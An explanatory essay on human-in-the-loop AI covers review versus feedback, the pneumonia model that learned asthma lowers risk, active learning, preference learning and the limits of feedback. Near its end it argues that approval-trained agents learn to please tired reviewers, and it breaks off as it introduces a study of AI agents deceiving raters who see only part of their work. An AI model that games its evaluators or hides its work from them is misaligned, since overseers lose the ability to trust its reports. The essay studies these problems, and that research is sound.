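# Human-in-the-loop decision making with AI: what feedback can and cannot fix in a learned system

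## Two ways of keeping a person in the loop

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in its work. In artificial intelligence, the phrase covers two jobs. In review, a person accepts, changes or rejects a single output, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision. In feedback, a person supplies labels, corrections, comparisons or other input that engineers use to change the system itself. The system is usually a learned one, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by hand.

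*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises an attack, and in machine learning the human provides training material. The first two roles are forms of review, and the third is a form of feedback. Lawmakers have mostly been concerned with review. The European Union's AI Act, as Mitchell et al. summarise it, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can interpret a system's outputs, stay alert to their own over-reliance, and override or disregard its recommendations.

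Other writers classify human involvement differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a person in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in) or over the loop (setting goals and checking overall results). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reserves "in the loop" for someone without whom the process produces no output. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction by who decides, so a doctor who consults a model and then makes up her own mind has an AI in her loop. The person's position matters, since someone who approves an AI agent's general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its commands (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). Under all of these schemes, though, whether the system later behaves differently depends on whether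 anyone turns the person's judgement into feedback.

### What happens to an override

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. It helps the patient or applicant at hand, but it changes the model only if someone records it and the model is later trained on that record.

Often nobody uses people's corrections to change the system. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that medical devices using AI on the American market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. A radiologist could overrule such a device every day for a year without changing how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does allow some changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe planned modifications in advance, along with the methods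 for validating them, and the agency reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. This caution is sensible because a device that learned freely from its users would also learn their mistakes.

Hospitals that log overrides have mostly counted them as complaints. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper proposes training on these decisions instead, which requires a fuller record: the patient's condition, the recommendation, what the clinician did instead, who the clinician was, and what happened to the patient.

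Even a full record needs interpreting. A doctor may override a recommendation because she knows something absent from the chart, in which case engineers should give the model a new input. She may disagree on the same facts, in which case the model's ranking of treatments should change. She may lack time that day or be bound by a clinic protocol. Or she may never have started a patient on that drug and not trust herself to do it. In a hypothetical example from Singh and colleagues, 35 of 50 doctors turn down a sound recommendation out of such self-doubt, and a naive learning system counts the refusals as evidence against the recommendation and stops making it. The difficulty is real, but their scheme for interpreting overrides is a proposal with no published tests so far, and software would have to guess clinicians' motives because clinicians do not label them.

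*Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that learns from human review. When a person flags one of its automatic decisions as wrong, the software stores the case as a new observation. But it receives human answers only for cases that the model referred to a person or that a person chose to inspect, so errors that nobody checks are not recorded.

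### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s an American research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and re-analyses one of its data sets. The case is small enough to show each part of a learned system.

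The data were the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The representation, meaning the features and categories used to describe a model's inputs, consisted of 46 items such as age, heart rate and a history of asthma. The target, the quantity the model learns to predict, was death from pneumonia. The hypothesis class is the set of input-to-output rules that a learning method can produce. Plain logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight, so predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases. A neural network can combine features in almost any way. Fitting is the search through the hypothesis class for the rule whose predictions best match the recorded outcomes.

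The neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived.) But the project also tested a program that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying.

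Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that when researchers showed doctors the rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. They explained that asthmatic patients watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than others. The researchers could not confirm this explanation from the records, because none of the 46 features covers the treatment a patient received.

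If the doctors were right, the asthmatic patients labeled as survivors had survived, so a doctor checking the labels one by one would have approved them all. The rule was still dangerous for deciding whom to admit, since a hospital that followed it might have sent home asthmatic patients whom intensive care was keeping alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They dropped the networks because they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see.

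### Why more records would not have helped

To decide whether to admit an asthmatic patient, a hospital needs the probability that the patient would die at home. This is easy to confuse with the probability of death under the care hospitals customarily gave, which the records reflect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die under intensive care, that 25% would die at home, and that every asthmatic patient in the records got intensive care. A model would estimate the risk at 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 such records and 0.14 with 100,000. Collecting more of these records would make the estimate more precise but would never move it towards 25%. No hospital may send a random half of its asthmatic patients home to measure the death rate there, because that would endanger their lives.

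A better learning method has the same problem. When Caruana and his co-authors fitted a much newer kind of model to the old records, it found the asthma pattern again. It also found lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The rule-learning program had missed these two patterns, and the team suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

The same puzzle can appear in data from newer patients. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found that, among people with COVID-19 in Spain, those with asthma had 22% lower odds of death. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which pooled seven studies from three continents, found no clear difference. COVID-19 is a different disease, and neither result shows what would happen to an asthmatic patient left untreated.

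### How a doctor could remove the rule

The newer model was a generalised additive model, which has a simple form:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that a person can look at, and other terms cover pairs of features. They can remove the asthma rule without changing the rest of the model, by setting f₂ to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

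In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, built an editing tool for such models and used it on this one with a physician. They flattened the asthma term, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk. They called the edit conservative because the true risk may well be higher. The physician knew the direction of the error, but no one could supply the correct number.

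They also corrected a drop in predicted risk above the age of 100, where the model had treated patients as if they were about thirty years younger. The correction lowered accuracy by 0.0004, and two of the 28 patients affected went from a right prediction to a wrong one. A corrected model will tend to score lower on records that contain the fault, so someone has to accept the lower score on other grounds.

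Deleting asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem, according to Caruana's later account, although he and his colleagues had listed it among the possible repairs for a neural network. Features overlap, so when one is removed and the model is retrained, the terms for related features take up part of its effect, and people would not think to look for asthma there.

### Forms of feedback

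Editing a curve is an unusual kind of feedback. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues) groups the common kinds by what the teacher does. The teacher can show the system an example of the right behaviour, categorise a case, sort several options by preference, or evaluate an action in detail, perhaps by stepping in to correct it.

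A label is the simplest kind of feedback, giving an answer for one case and no reason. A correction gives the system more information because it replaces a poor output with a better one. Comparisons are useful where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, but a person choosing between two equally bad options cannot use the comparison to describe a good one. In an explanation, a person tells the system which features should matter, for instance that asthma should never count as protective. An edit changes the model directly and needs no new cases.

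The form of feedback mattered for the asthma rule because more labels would have confirmed it, while an explanation or an edit could remove it. But an edit can introduce a mistake just as easily. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan repayment model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, but two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they felt people should not get lower scores for having no debt.

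### Six faults

Learned systems go wrong in more ways than the asthma rule, and the remedies differ. Six faults cover most of the ground.

1. Too little data. The records are sound but too few to fix the rule. The drop in risk above 100 is probably of this kind, since very few patients in the pneumonia data were 95 or older.
2. Wrong labels. The recorded answers are false. Nobody reported any in the pneumonia data, although one of the repairs that Caruana and colleagues mention would have created some on purpose, by marking every asthmatic patient as having died.
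3. A shortcut. A pattern predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Asthma went with survival because it went with intensive care.
4. A wrong target. The model predicts one quantity and its users need another. Caruana observes that an insurer setting aside money for future claims could use the asthma rule as it stood, because the insurer does want to know who dies under customary care.
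5. A missing category. The representation has no place for a distinction that matters. Treatment was absent from the 46 features. Heart rate had a smaller gap of the same sort: 91% of patients had the value zero, which stood both for "not measured" and for "assumed normal".
6. A changed world. The cases that the model meets in use differ from those it learned from, which researchers call distribution shift.

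The asthma rule is a shortcut, a wrong target and a missing category at once. If a hospital had acted on it, the care of asthmatics would have changed, and so would the conditions the model had learned from. All these names fit the same rule because each identifies a different place to intervene. Someone could edit the rule, change what the model predicts, or start recording treatment.

A model can itself change the world it makes predictions about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond better to it. Patients whom the treatment would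 have helped die sooner without it, and the model's ranking of patients then looks better than before.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about relying on people to monitor machines is older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of chemical plants and aircraft automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators. The operators' skills then fade for lack of practice, although taking over in an emergency requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators are also asked to check that an automatic controller is right when it was installed because it does the job better than they do, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

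Feedback has a separate history, which Natarajan and colleagues begin with John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959, a proposed program that would accept advice from people. In active learning, which came later, the algorithm selects the cases where its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. Interactive machine learning and machine teaching gave the person more of the initiative. The best-known method today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output a person would prefer, and the main model then trains to score well on the reward model. Chatbot developers rely on RLHF heavily, with mixed results.

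These two approaches now overlap, because users approve an AI agent's actions as it works, and developers may treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a tired reviewer who approves any fluent plan will eventually teach the system to produce fluent plans. They make this argument in a position paper and have not measured the effect.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

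A mathematical proof can show that no amount of a given kind of feedback will settle a given question. The result holds for every system that meets the proof's assumptions, but a real hospital may not meet them. In training experiments, researchers can plant a fault, apply feedback and see whether the fault goes away, but they already know what fault to look for. Experiments on people who review AI advice can isolate the effect of the advice, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. However, participants usually work for an hour or so on cases with known answers, and their mistakes harm no patients.

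Field trials come closest to measuring what matters, which is whether people fare better with the system than without it. But they are slow and costly, and the model may be out of date by the time results come out. Records of systems in use are cheaper and far larger. They are also easy to misread, because predictive accuracy can rise while patients do worse, as in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no feature. They prove that if a model's risk estimates are correct both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed no one's outcome and so was no use for deciding on treatment.

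Case reports show that a fault can occur and often how it came about, but not how common it is. The pneumonia model is one such case. No hospital used it and no patient was harmed. The fault was found because one of the several methods being tested happened to produce rules that a person could read.

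## Theory of how feedback changes a model's view of a problem

Several rules in a hypothesis class often fit the same records about equally well. One way to understand feedback is as evidence about which of those rules is right. Each rule starts with some weight, meaning the probability that it is the correct one, and each piece of feedback shifts weight towards the rules that predicted it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For two rules A and B,

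new odds of A against B = old odds × P(feedback if A is right) ÷ P(feedback if B is right)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this calculation to robots that learn what people want. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether a person compares two movements, demonstrates one, pushes the robot's arm aside or switches the robot off. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the choice is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

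### The pneumonia example in numbers

Suppose a model of pneumonia risk has two candidate rules. Under "asthma protects", asthmatic patients are less likely to die wherever doctors treat them. Under "the care protects", they survive because hospitals send them to intensive care, and at home they would be in more danger than other patients. Suppose also that the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of "asthma protects". (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

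The model now receives a thousand past records of asthmatic patients, all of whom went to intensive care. Both rules predict the same low death rate for these patients, so the records don't change the odds. The odds are still 9 to 1, and "the care protects" still has a probability of 10%.

An engineer then asks a doctor about a case on which the rules disagree, whether an asthmatic patient with pneumonia who stays at home is in more danger than a similar patient without asthma. The doctor says yes. If doctors answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, this answer is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as likely under "the care protects" as under the other rule. The odds become 19 to 9 in favour of "the care protects", a probability of about 68%. A second doctor, asked independently, gives the same answer, which raises the odds to 361 to 9, or about 98%.

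The result depends heavily on how reliable the doctors are. If they were right only 75% of the time, each answer would multiply the odds by 3, and two answers would raise the probability that the care protects to only 50%. If both doctors were mistaken, their answers would move the model just as far in the wrong direction.

Independence matters as much. If the second doctor just repeats the first, the second answer adds nothing and the probability should stay at 68%, but an engineer who assumes independence will calculate 98%. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that learning methods usually treat people as noisy but unbiased. Real feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and it changes over time. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but not a mistake that all the doctors share.

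The calculation also requires knowing what the person could have chosen instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this problem for robots. The same requirement applies to overrides. If a hospital does not stock a drug, a doctor's failure to prescribe it there is no evidence against the drug.

Few learning methods carry out the full calculation that Bayes' rule requires. A neural network can represent far too many rules to list, and training adjusts it step by step towards one that fits the data well. As Jeon and colleagues note, methods for learning what people want usually approximate the calculation or look only for the best-fitting answer. Bayes' rule is still a useful standard because it shows how much a piece of feedback could teach a model that made full use of it.

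### Feedback informs only where the rules disagree

The thousand records had no effect because both rules gave the same result for every one. Feedback can help a model choose between the remaining rules only if they predict different feedback, and the amount of feedback is a poor guide to whether they do.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the point with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. The robot must learn how much its owner cares about keeping off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal. The owner compares a path across the rug with a path around it, and chooses the second. This choice rules out every hypothesis on which walking on the rug is good. But both paths end at the goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether the owner wants the robot to get there. A demonstration gives information about this because the owner could have shown the robot a path that ended somewhere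 else.

Engineers can estimate the value of a question before anyone answers it. Cui and colleagues define this value as the expected fall in uncertainty about the model's parameters. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. At odds of 9 to 1, the uncertainty between the two pneumonia rules is 0.47 bits. Another record of an asthmatic patient in intensive care would not change it, but asking the doctor the question would reduce it to 0.17 bits on average.

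That is only an average, however. The doctor's actual answer raised the uncertainty to 0.91 bits, because it brought the probabilities of two rules, previously 90% and 10%, much closer together. The model had been confident in the wrong rule, but a developer who saw it become less confident after the correction might think the correction had damaged it.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Active learning aims to choose questions carefully, because some may be more useful than others. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* explains the idea with the example of a cut-off on a line.

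If a hospital ranks 1,000 patients from lowest to highest breathing rate, and a doctor would admit everyone at or above some cut-off, the hypothesis class contains 1,000 possible cut-offs. The algorithm first queries the doctor about patient 500. If the doctor would admit that patient, the cut-off is at 500 or lower, which rules out half of the possibilities, and the next query is about patient 250. Each answer halves the number of cut-offs left, so ten answers are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

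Labelling patients in random order takes much longer. To find the exact cut-off, the doctor needs labels for the closest patient on each side of it, and would label about 667 patients on average before reaching both. The reduction in labelling from choosing patients well grows with the size of the problem. Dasgupta estimates that about 20 well-chosen labels can replace a million random ones.

An algorithm can save labels without finding the best possible question. One simple method takes cases as they arrive and requests a label only when the rules that fit all the earlier answers give different labels for the case. Otherwise, it fills in the label itself. Dasgupta calls this approach "mellow" and finds it surprising that it also often needs exponentially fewer labels.

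A common shortcut is to keep only the best rule so far and request labels for the cases nearest its cut-off. This can fail badly, as in an example of Dasgupta's where 90% of the cases lie in two large groups at the ends of a line and the rest lie in two small groups between them. The first few random labels probably come from the large groups, so the algorithm places its cut-off somewhere in the middle and then requests labels only for cases near it. It never requests labels for one of the small groups, which it misclassifies. Its error rate stays at 5% however many labels it receives, although a better cut-off would give 2.5%. An algorithm that keeps every rule still consistent with the labels avoids this problem, because some of those rules classify the neglected group differently.

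### What noise does to the saving

Plain binary search breaks down if the doctor sometimes gives the wrong answer, because a single mistake eliminates the half of the line that contains the cut-off. The remedy is to reweight positions by Bayes' rule instead of eliminating them. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the number of questions needed to find one of n positions as roughly

log₂ n ÷ (1 − H(p))

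where p is the chance of a wrong answer and H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, that this chance creates. For 1,000 positions, about 14 questions are enough if 5% of answers are wrong, and about 19 if 10% are. At 25% the number rises to about 53, and at 40% to about 343.

The formula comes from information theory. Finding the cut-off is like receiving a ten-bit message over a noisy line, where each answer carries less than one bit. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the result to people who make one kind of mistake more often than the other, such as a doctor who is more likely to admit a patient unnecessarily than to send one home wrongly.

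These results assume that the error rate is the same for every question, which is optimistic. Doctors probably disagree most about patients close to the cut-off, who are the patients active learning selects. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, points out that most guarantees of large savings assume low noise and simple hypothesis classes. Zhu's method still achieves an exponential saving without assuming low noise, by letting the model decline to decide uncertain cases, with a fixed penalty each time. Someone still has to review those cases, which offsets some of the labelling work saved.

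Active learning also helps less when no rule in the class is right about every case. If the best available rule is wrong 10% of the time, active learning needs roughly a tenth as many labels as random labelling to get close to that rule, ignoring constants and smaller terms. That is a much smaller reduction than going from a million labels to 20. For two decades theorists did not know whether every hypothesis class benefits under these conditions. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that every class does, with the number of labels multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule in the class.

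In tasks with many steps, it also matters whether the feedback covers the expert's attempts or the learner's. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who makes random mistakes. A learner can copy recordings of the expert, or it can make its own attempts and ask the expert what to do at each step. To match a mistake-free version of the expert, a learner that copies needs a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A learner that makes its own attempts needs a number that grows only polynomially, provided it knows how the expert tends to err. A rough calculation suggests why. If the expert errs on 5% of steps, only about one in 170 recordings of 100 steps has no mistakes. In the paper's experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, learning from the learner's own attempts also worked better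 when the expert was noisy. The experts were artificial, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer.

### What richer hypothesis classes do to the saving

The cut-off example works well because any answer about a patient in the middle is informative. Suppose instead that a model is wrong about a small band of patients somewhere on the line, and we want to find where the band begins and ends. If the band contains 100 of the 1,000 patients, about ten random questions will usually find one of them, and binary search can then find both ends. If it contains a single patient, nearly every answer rules out only one possibility. Even a perfect strategy needs about 500 questions to have a 50% chance of finding that patient.

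Dasgupta proves a general version of this result in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Within a single hypothesis class, some rules take very few labels to find, while others take about as many as random labelling would. The hard ones differ from the default in only a few cases. When people check outputs one at a time for rare faults, choosing the cases cleverly may therefore not help much until someone has found the first failure.

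Broader questions can reduce the number needed. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) lets the algorithm query whether every case in a given region has the same label. Asking whether the model is right about all of the first 500 patients would halve the search, and ten such questions would locate the single bad case. Any hypothesis class of limited complexity has a family of questions for which the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. But a person must be able to answer them. A doctor who knows that asthma does not make pneumonia safer can answer for all asthmatic patients at once, while someone who can only judge individual charts would have to read every one.

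### Learning from comparisons

Much of the feedback used to train chatbots consists of choices between two answers. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula behind these predictions is the two-option case of Jeon and colleagues' account of choice. Their account also has a parameter for how reliably a person picks the better option, and tripling it would raise the 73% to 95%.

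Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. If the person picks A, which the model had rated more probable, the gradient pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given to B. If the person picks B, the push is 0.73 in the opposite direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward, so it closely resembles the simplest pneumonia model. It also warns against reading the formula as a claim that human values are single numbers.

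Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the scores to add up to zero. A high score shows that people would probably prefer an answer to those with lower scores, but the answer may still not be good enough to use.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce people's choices. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More comparisons would not improve the predictions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases training finds the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight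 to pairs that people compared more often. The developers' choice of which pairs to show can therefore change the scores even when nobody's preferences have changed.

When the formula does fit, Pukdee and colleagues find that a model's learning speed depends on how clear-cut the preferences are and how well the comparisons link the answers to one another. If people compare answers only within two separate groups, the data don't determine how the groups rank against each other.

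### Which errors more feedback reduces

Learning theory divides a model's avoidable error into three parts. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, define them by comparing the model with a series of better ones. Invented error rates make the definitions easier to follow:

| Rule | Wrong on new cases | What the increase represents |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule using the recorded inputs | 10% | |
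| Best rule in the hypothesis class | 14% | Approximation error: 4 points |
| Rule that best fits the training records | 19% | Estimation error: 5 points |
| Rule that training actually produced | 20% | Optimisation error: 1 point |

Approximation error arises because the model class doesn't contain a good enough rule. Estimation error arises because limited data can make the wrong rule look best, and optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the rule that best fits the data.

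More labels reduce estimation error. The rate depends on the problem, but halving the 5 points typically takes two to four times as many labels. More labels do not reduce the 4 points of approximation error, and reducing the last point requires more computation or a better training algorithm. Engineers can reduce approximation error by choosing a larger hypothesis class, but the algorithm must then select from more rules using the same records, so estimation error tends to rise.

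Heart rate in the pneumonia data illustrates approximation error. Caruana and colleagues found high risk at both very low and very high heart rates. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so it can't represent that pattern no matter how many patients it is trained on. The additive model, which can fit a curve to each feature, raised the AUC from 0.843 to 0.854 on the same records. Adding ten terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.857. But random forests, which can combine features much more freely, reached only 0.846, so a more flexible method is not always more accurate.

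Approximation, estimation and optimisation error all measure how well a model predicts recorded outcomes, and the asthma rule predicts those outcomes well. A model could therefore have none of these errors and still rate asthmatic patients as safe to send home.

### Three depths of change

Feedback makes its shallowest change when it reweights rules the model can already express. The pneumonia project's logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing one weight would correct this. The Bayesian calculation makes the same kind of change, as do labels and comparisons when the features stay fixed.

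A deeper change alters the features, so that the model represents the same records differently. In the additive model, for example, the software selected ten pair terms from 1,035 possible pairs, and each term lets the effect of one measurement depend on another. A doctor might instead suggest combining asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain into a single feature for conditions that bring people to hospital early. Neural networks form their own features during training, so ordinary labels can also change them. But the people supplying the labels do not control which features change, and they may not be able to tell afterwards which ones did.

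The deepest change adds a new category or rule. "The care protects" is a rule about treatment, which the pneumonia data left out. The calculation above started this rule at 10%, which was possible only if someone had already added it. In the original model its weight was zero, and multiplying zero by 19 still gives zero, however many doctors answer. Their answers would instead have strengthened the nearest rule the model could express, perhaps "asthma raises risk". That rule would be safer for deciding whom to admit, but wrong about the patients who did receive intensive care.

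To add the missing rule, someone has to think of it and start recording treatment. They also need asthmatic patients who were treated differently from one another, because if all of them went to intensive care, the treatment data could not distinguish the two rules. In the pneumonia project, doctors came up with the idea. They would have had no way to record it if the researchers had only asked them to mark each patient as high or low risk.

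## Theory of what more feedback of the same kind cannot settle

A fact is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would settle it. The danger of treating asthmatic patients at home, for instance, was not identifiable from the pneumonia records. Human feedback can also leave questions open, however much of it is collected. Theorists have worked out several cases where this happens, and in most of them another kind of evidence would answer the question.

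### When two possibilities draw the same response

Suppose a company pays people to label comments as toxic or safe, but its instructions don't mention sarcasm. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of the comment "That was a brilliant move, genius", which is toxic if sarcastic attacks count but safe if only literal insults do. The labellers don't know which rule the company intends, so they would give the same labels in either case.

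Let D be the share of comments on which the two readings disagree. Anahtarci proves that no learning method can guarantee an error rate below D/2. The argument takes four steps:

1. The labels would be the same under either reading, so the model that learns from them would be the same too.
2. On a comment where the readings disagree, the model's answer is wrong under at least one of them.
3. The model's error rate under one reading plus its error rate under the other is therefore at least D.
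4. Two numbers that add up to at least D cannot both be less than D/2.

If the readings disagree on 10% of comments, the model gets at least 5% of comments wrong under one of them. This minimum does not depend on the number of labels, so it is the same for a million labels as for a hundred.

The floor applies to the worse of the two cases, and a developer who guesses well can do better. Choosing a reading by coin toss gives an expected error of 5% whichever reading is right. A developer who is 90% sure that the company wants sarcasm marked, and trains the model that way, has an expected error of 1%. But the labels can't provide that confidence. Anahtarci also extends the result to cases with more possible answers. Where three labels are all defensible, no method can guarantee an error rate below two-thirds.

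The floor holds only if the responses are exactly the same. Suppose labellers would mark a sarcastic comment as toxic 51% of the time if the company meant one reading and 50% of the time if it meant the other. About 27,000 labels would then be enough to tell the readings apart with 95% reliability. Any difference in how people respond lets the floor fall towards zero as labels accumulate, though perhaps very slowly.

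In Anahtarci's paper, the labels come from a language model used in place of people, but the argument is the same. An audit of one small model, Qwen 2.5–3B, on one task found a floor above zero for one wording of the instructions but could not establish any floor for a paraphrase. Even with such limited evidence, the company should fix the website's problem by saying whether sarcasm counts.

Comparisons can hide a similar ambiguity. Suppose people choose between answers A and B, and the choices split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that at least three explanations fit. Everyone may be wavering, there may be two firm camps, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to pick. More forced choices from anonymous people can't distinguish these explanations, but two changes to the procedure can:

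| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People pick "neither" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer has reason to average the answers if people waver, to give different users different outputs if they fall into firm camps, and to ask a better question if they have no preference. Saravanan and co-authors prove that separating all the explanations requires both repeat questions and a "neither" option, and that a smaller set of extra questions alongside the ordinary ones is enough. They tested the method only on synthetic data, where remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second.

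### Inferring what people want from what they do

Learning people's preferences from their behaviour raises a harder problem, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

The reward function scores how much the person values each thing she could do. The planner is how she turns those values into actions, including her biases and errors. An observer sees only her behaviour and has to work out both.

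A doctor who sends asthmatic patients to intensive care may want them to live and reason well about how to achieve that. Or she may want them to die and get every decision backwards, or want nothing in particular and follow fixed habits. All three accounts predict the same actions, so we could not tell which is true by watching her for longer, or even by knowing what she would do in every possible situation. The proof is that for any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

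Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A doctor who wants the opposite of what a sensible doctor wants, and who acts against those wants, takes about as long to describe as the sensible doctor, since the description adds only two minus signs. The account based on habits is even shorter, because it describes only the behaviour.

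A realistic account of a person has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The account would have to include how strong this effect is, which goods it applies to, and why it occurs. A learner that prefers simple explanations would therefore tend to reject the realistic one. This last step is a conjecture that they argue for but do not prove.

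The result rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with assumptions about how people err. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get purely from observation. The Bradley-Terry model has its own assumption, that people usually pick the better option and err only at random. This excludes the doctor who gets everything backwards, but it means the model treats systematic mistakes as preferences.

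Suppose the assumption about errors is correct. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what unlimited data would still leave open. Often several reward functions fit the data, but they differ in ways that don't change any decision, such as adding ten points to every course of action. For most kinds of data they study, the remaining ambiguity does not affect which behaviour is best in the setting the data came from.

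If a person's comparisons contain no mistakes, they show which outcomes the person prefers but not by how much. Suppose someone always ranks outcome A above B and B above C, and a robot must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and the robot should choose B. If they are worth 5, 2 and 0, the gamble is worth 2.5 and the robot should take it. The ranking is the same in both cases, so more error-free rankings of these three outcomes would never settle the choice.

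A person whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula gives the robot more information. She would choose A over B 73% of the time with the first set of values and 95% of the time with the second, so the robot can infer the strength of her preference from how often she errs. This works only if the formula describes her errors correctly, so asking her about the gamble itself would be safer.

The ambiguity becomes more serious when developers use a learned reward function in a new setting. Suppose a treatment in one hospital leads to a quick or a slow recovery with equal probability, and a model learns only from an expert's decisions to give it. At best the model can learn the treatment's average value, say 5. That average is consistent with a value of 10 for a quick recovery and 0 for a slow one, but also with 6 and 4. In a second hospital, where 90% of patients recover quickly, the treatment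 is worth 9 under the first pair of values and 5.8 under the second. Skalse and his co-authors prove that, for data of this kind, the learned value of an action can be wrong by any amount once the probabilities of its outcomes change. More demonstrations from the first hospital would not narrow the possibilities, but combining data from several settings does.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

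A person who rates an AI agent's work often sees only a summary of it or the final result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF does when raters have this limited view. One of its examples is simple enough to work through in full.

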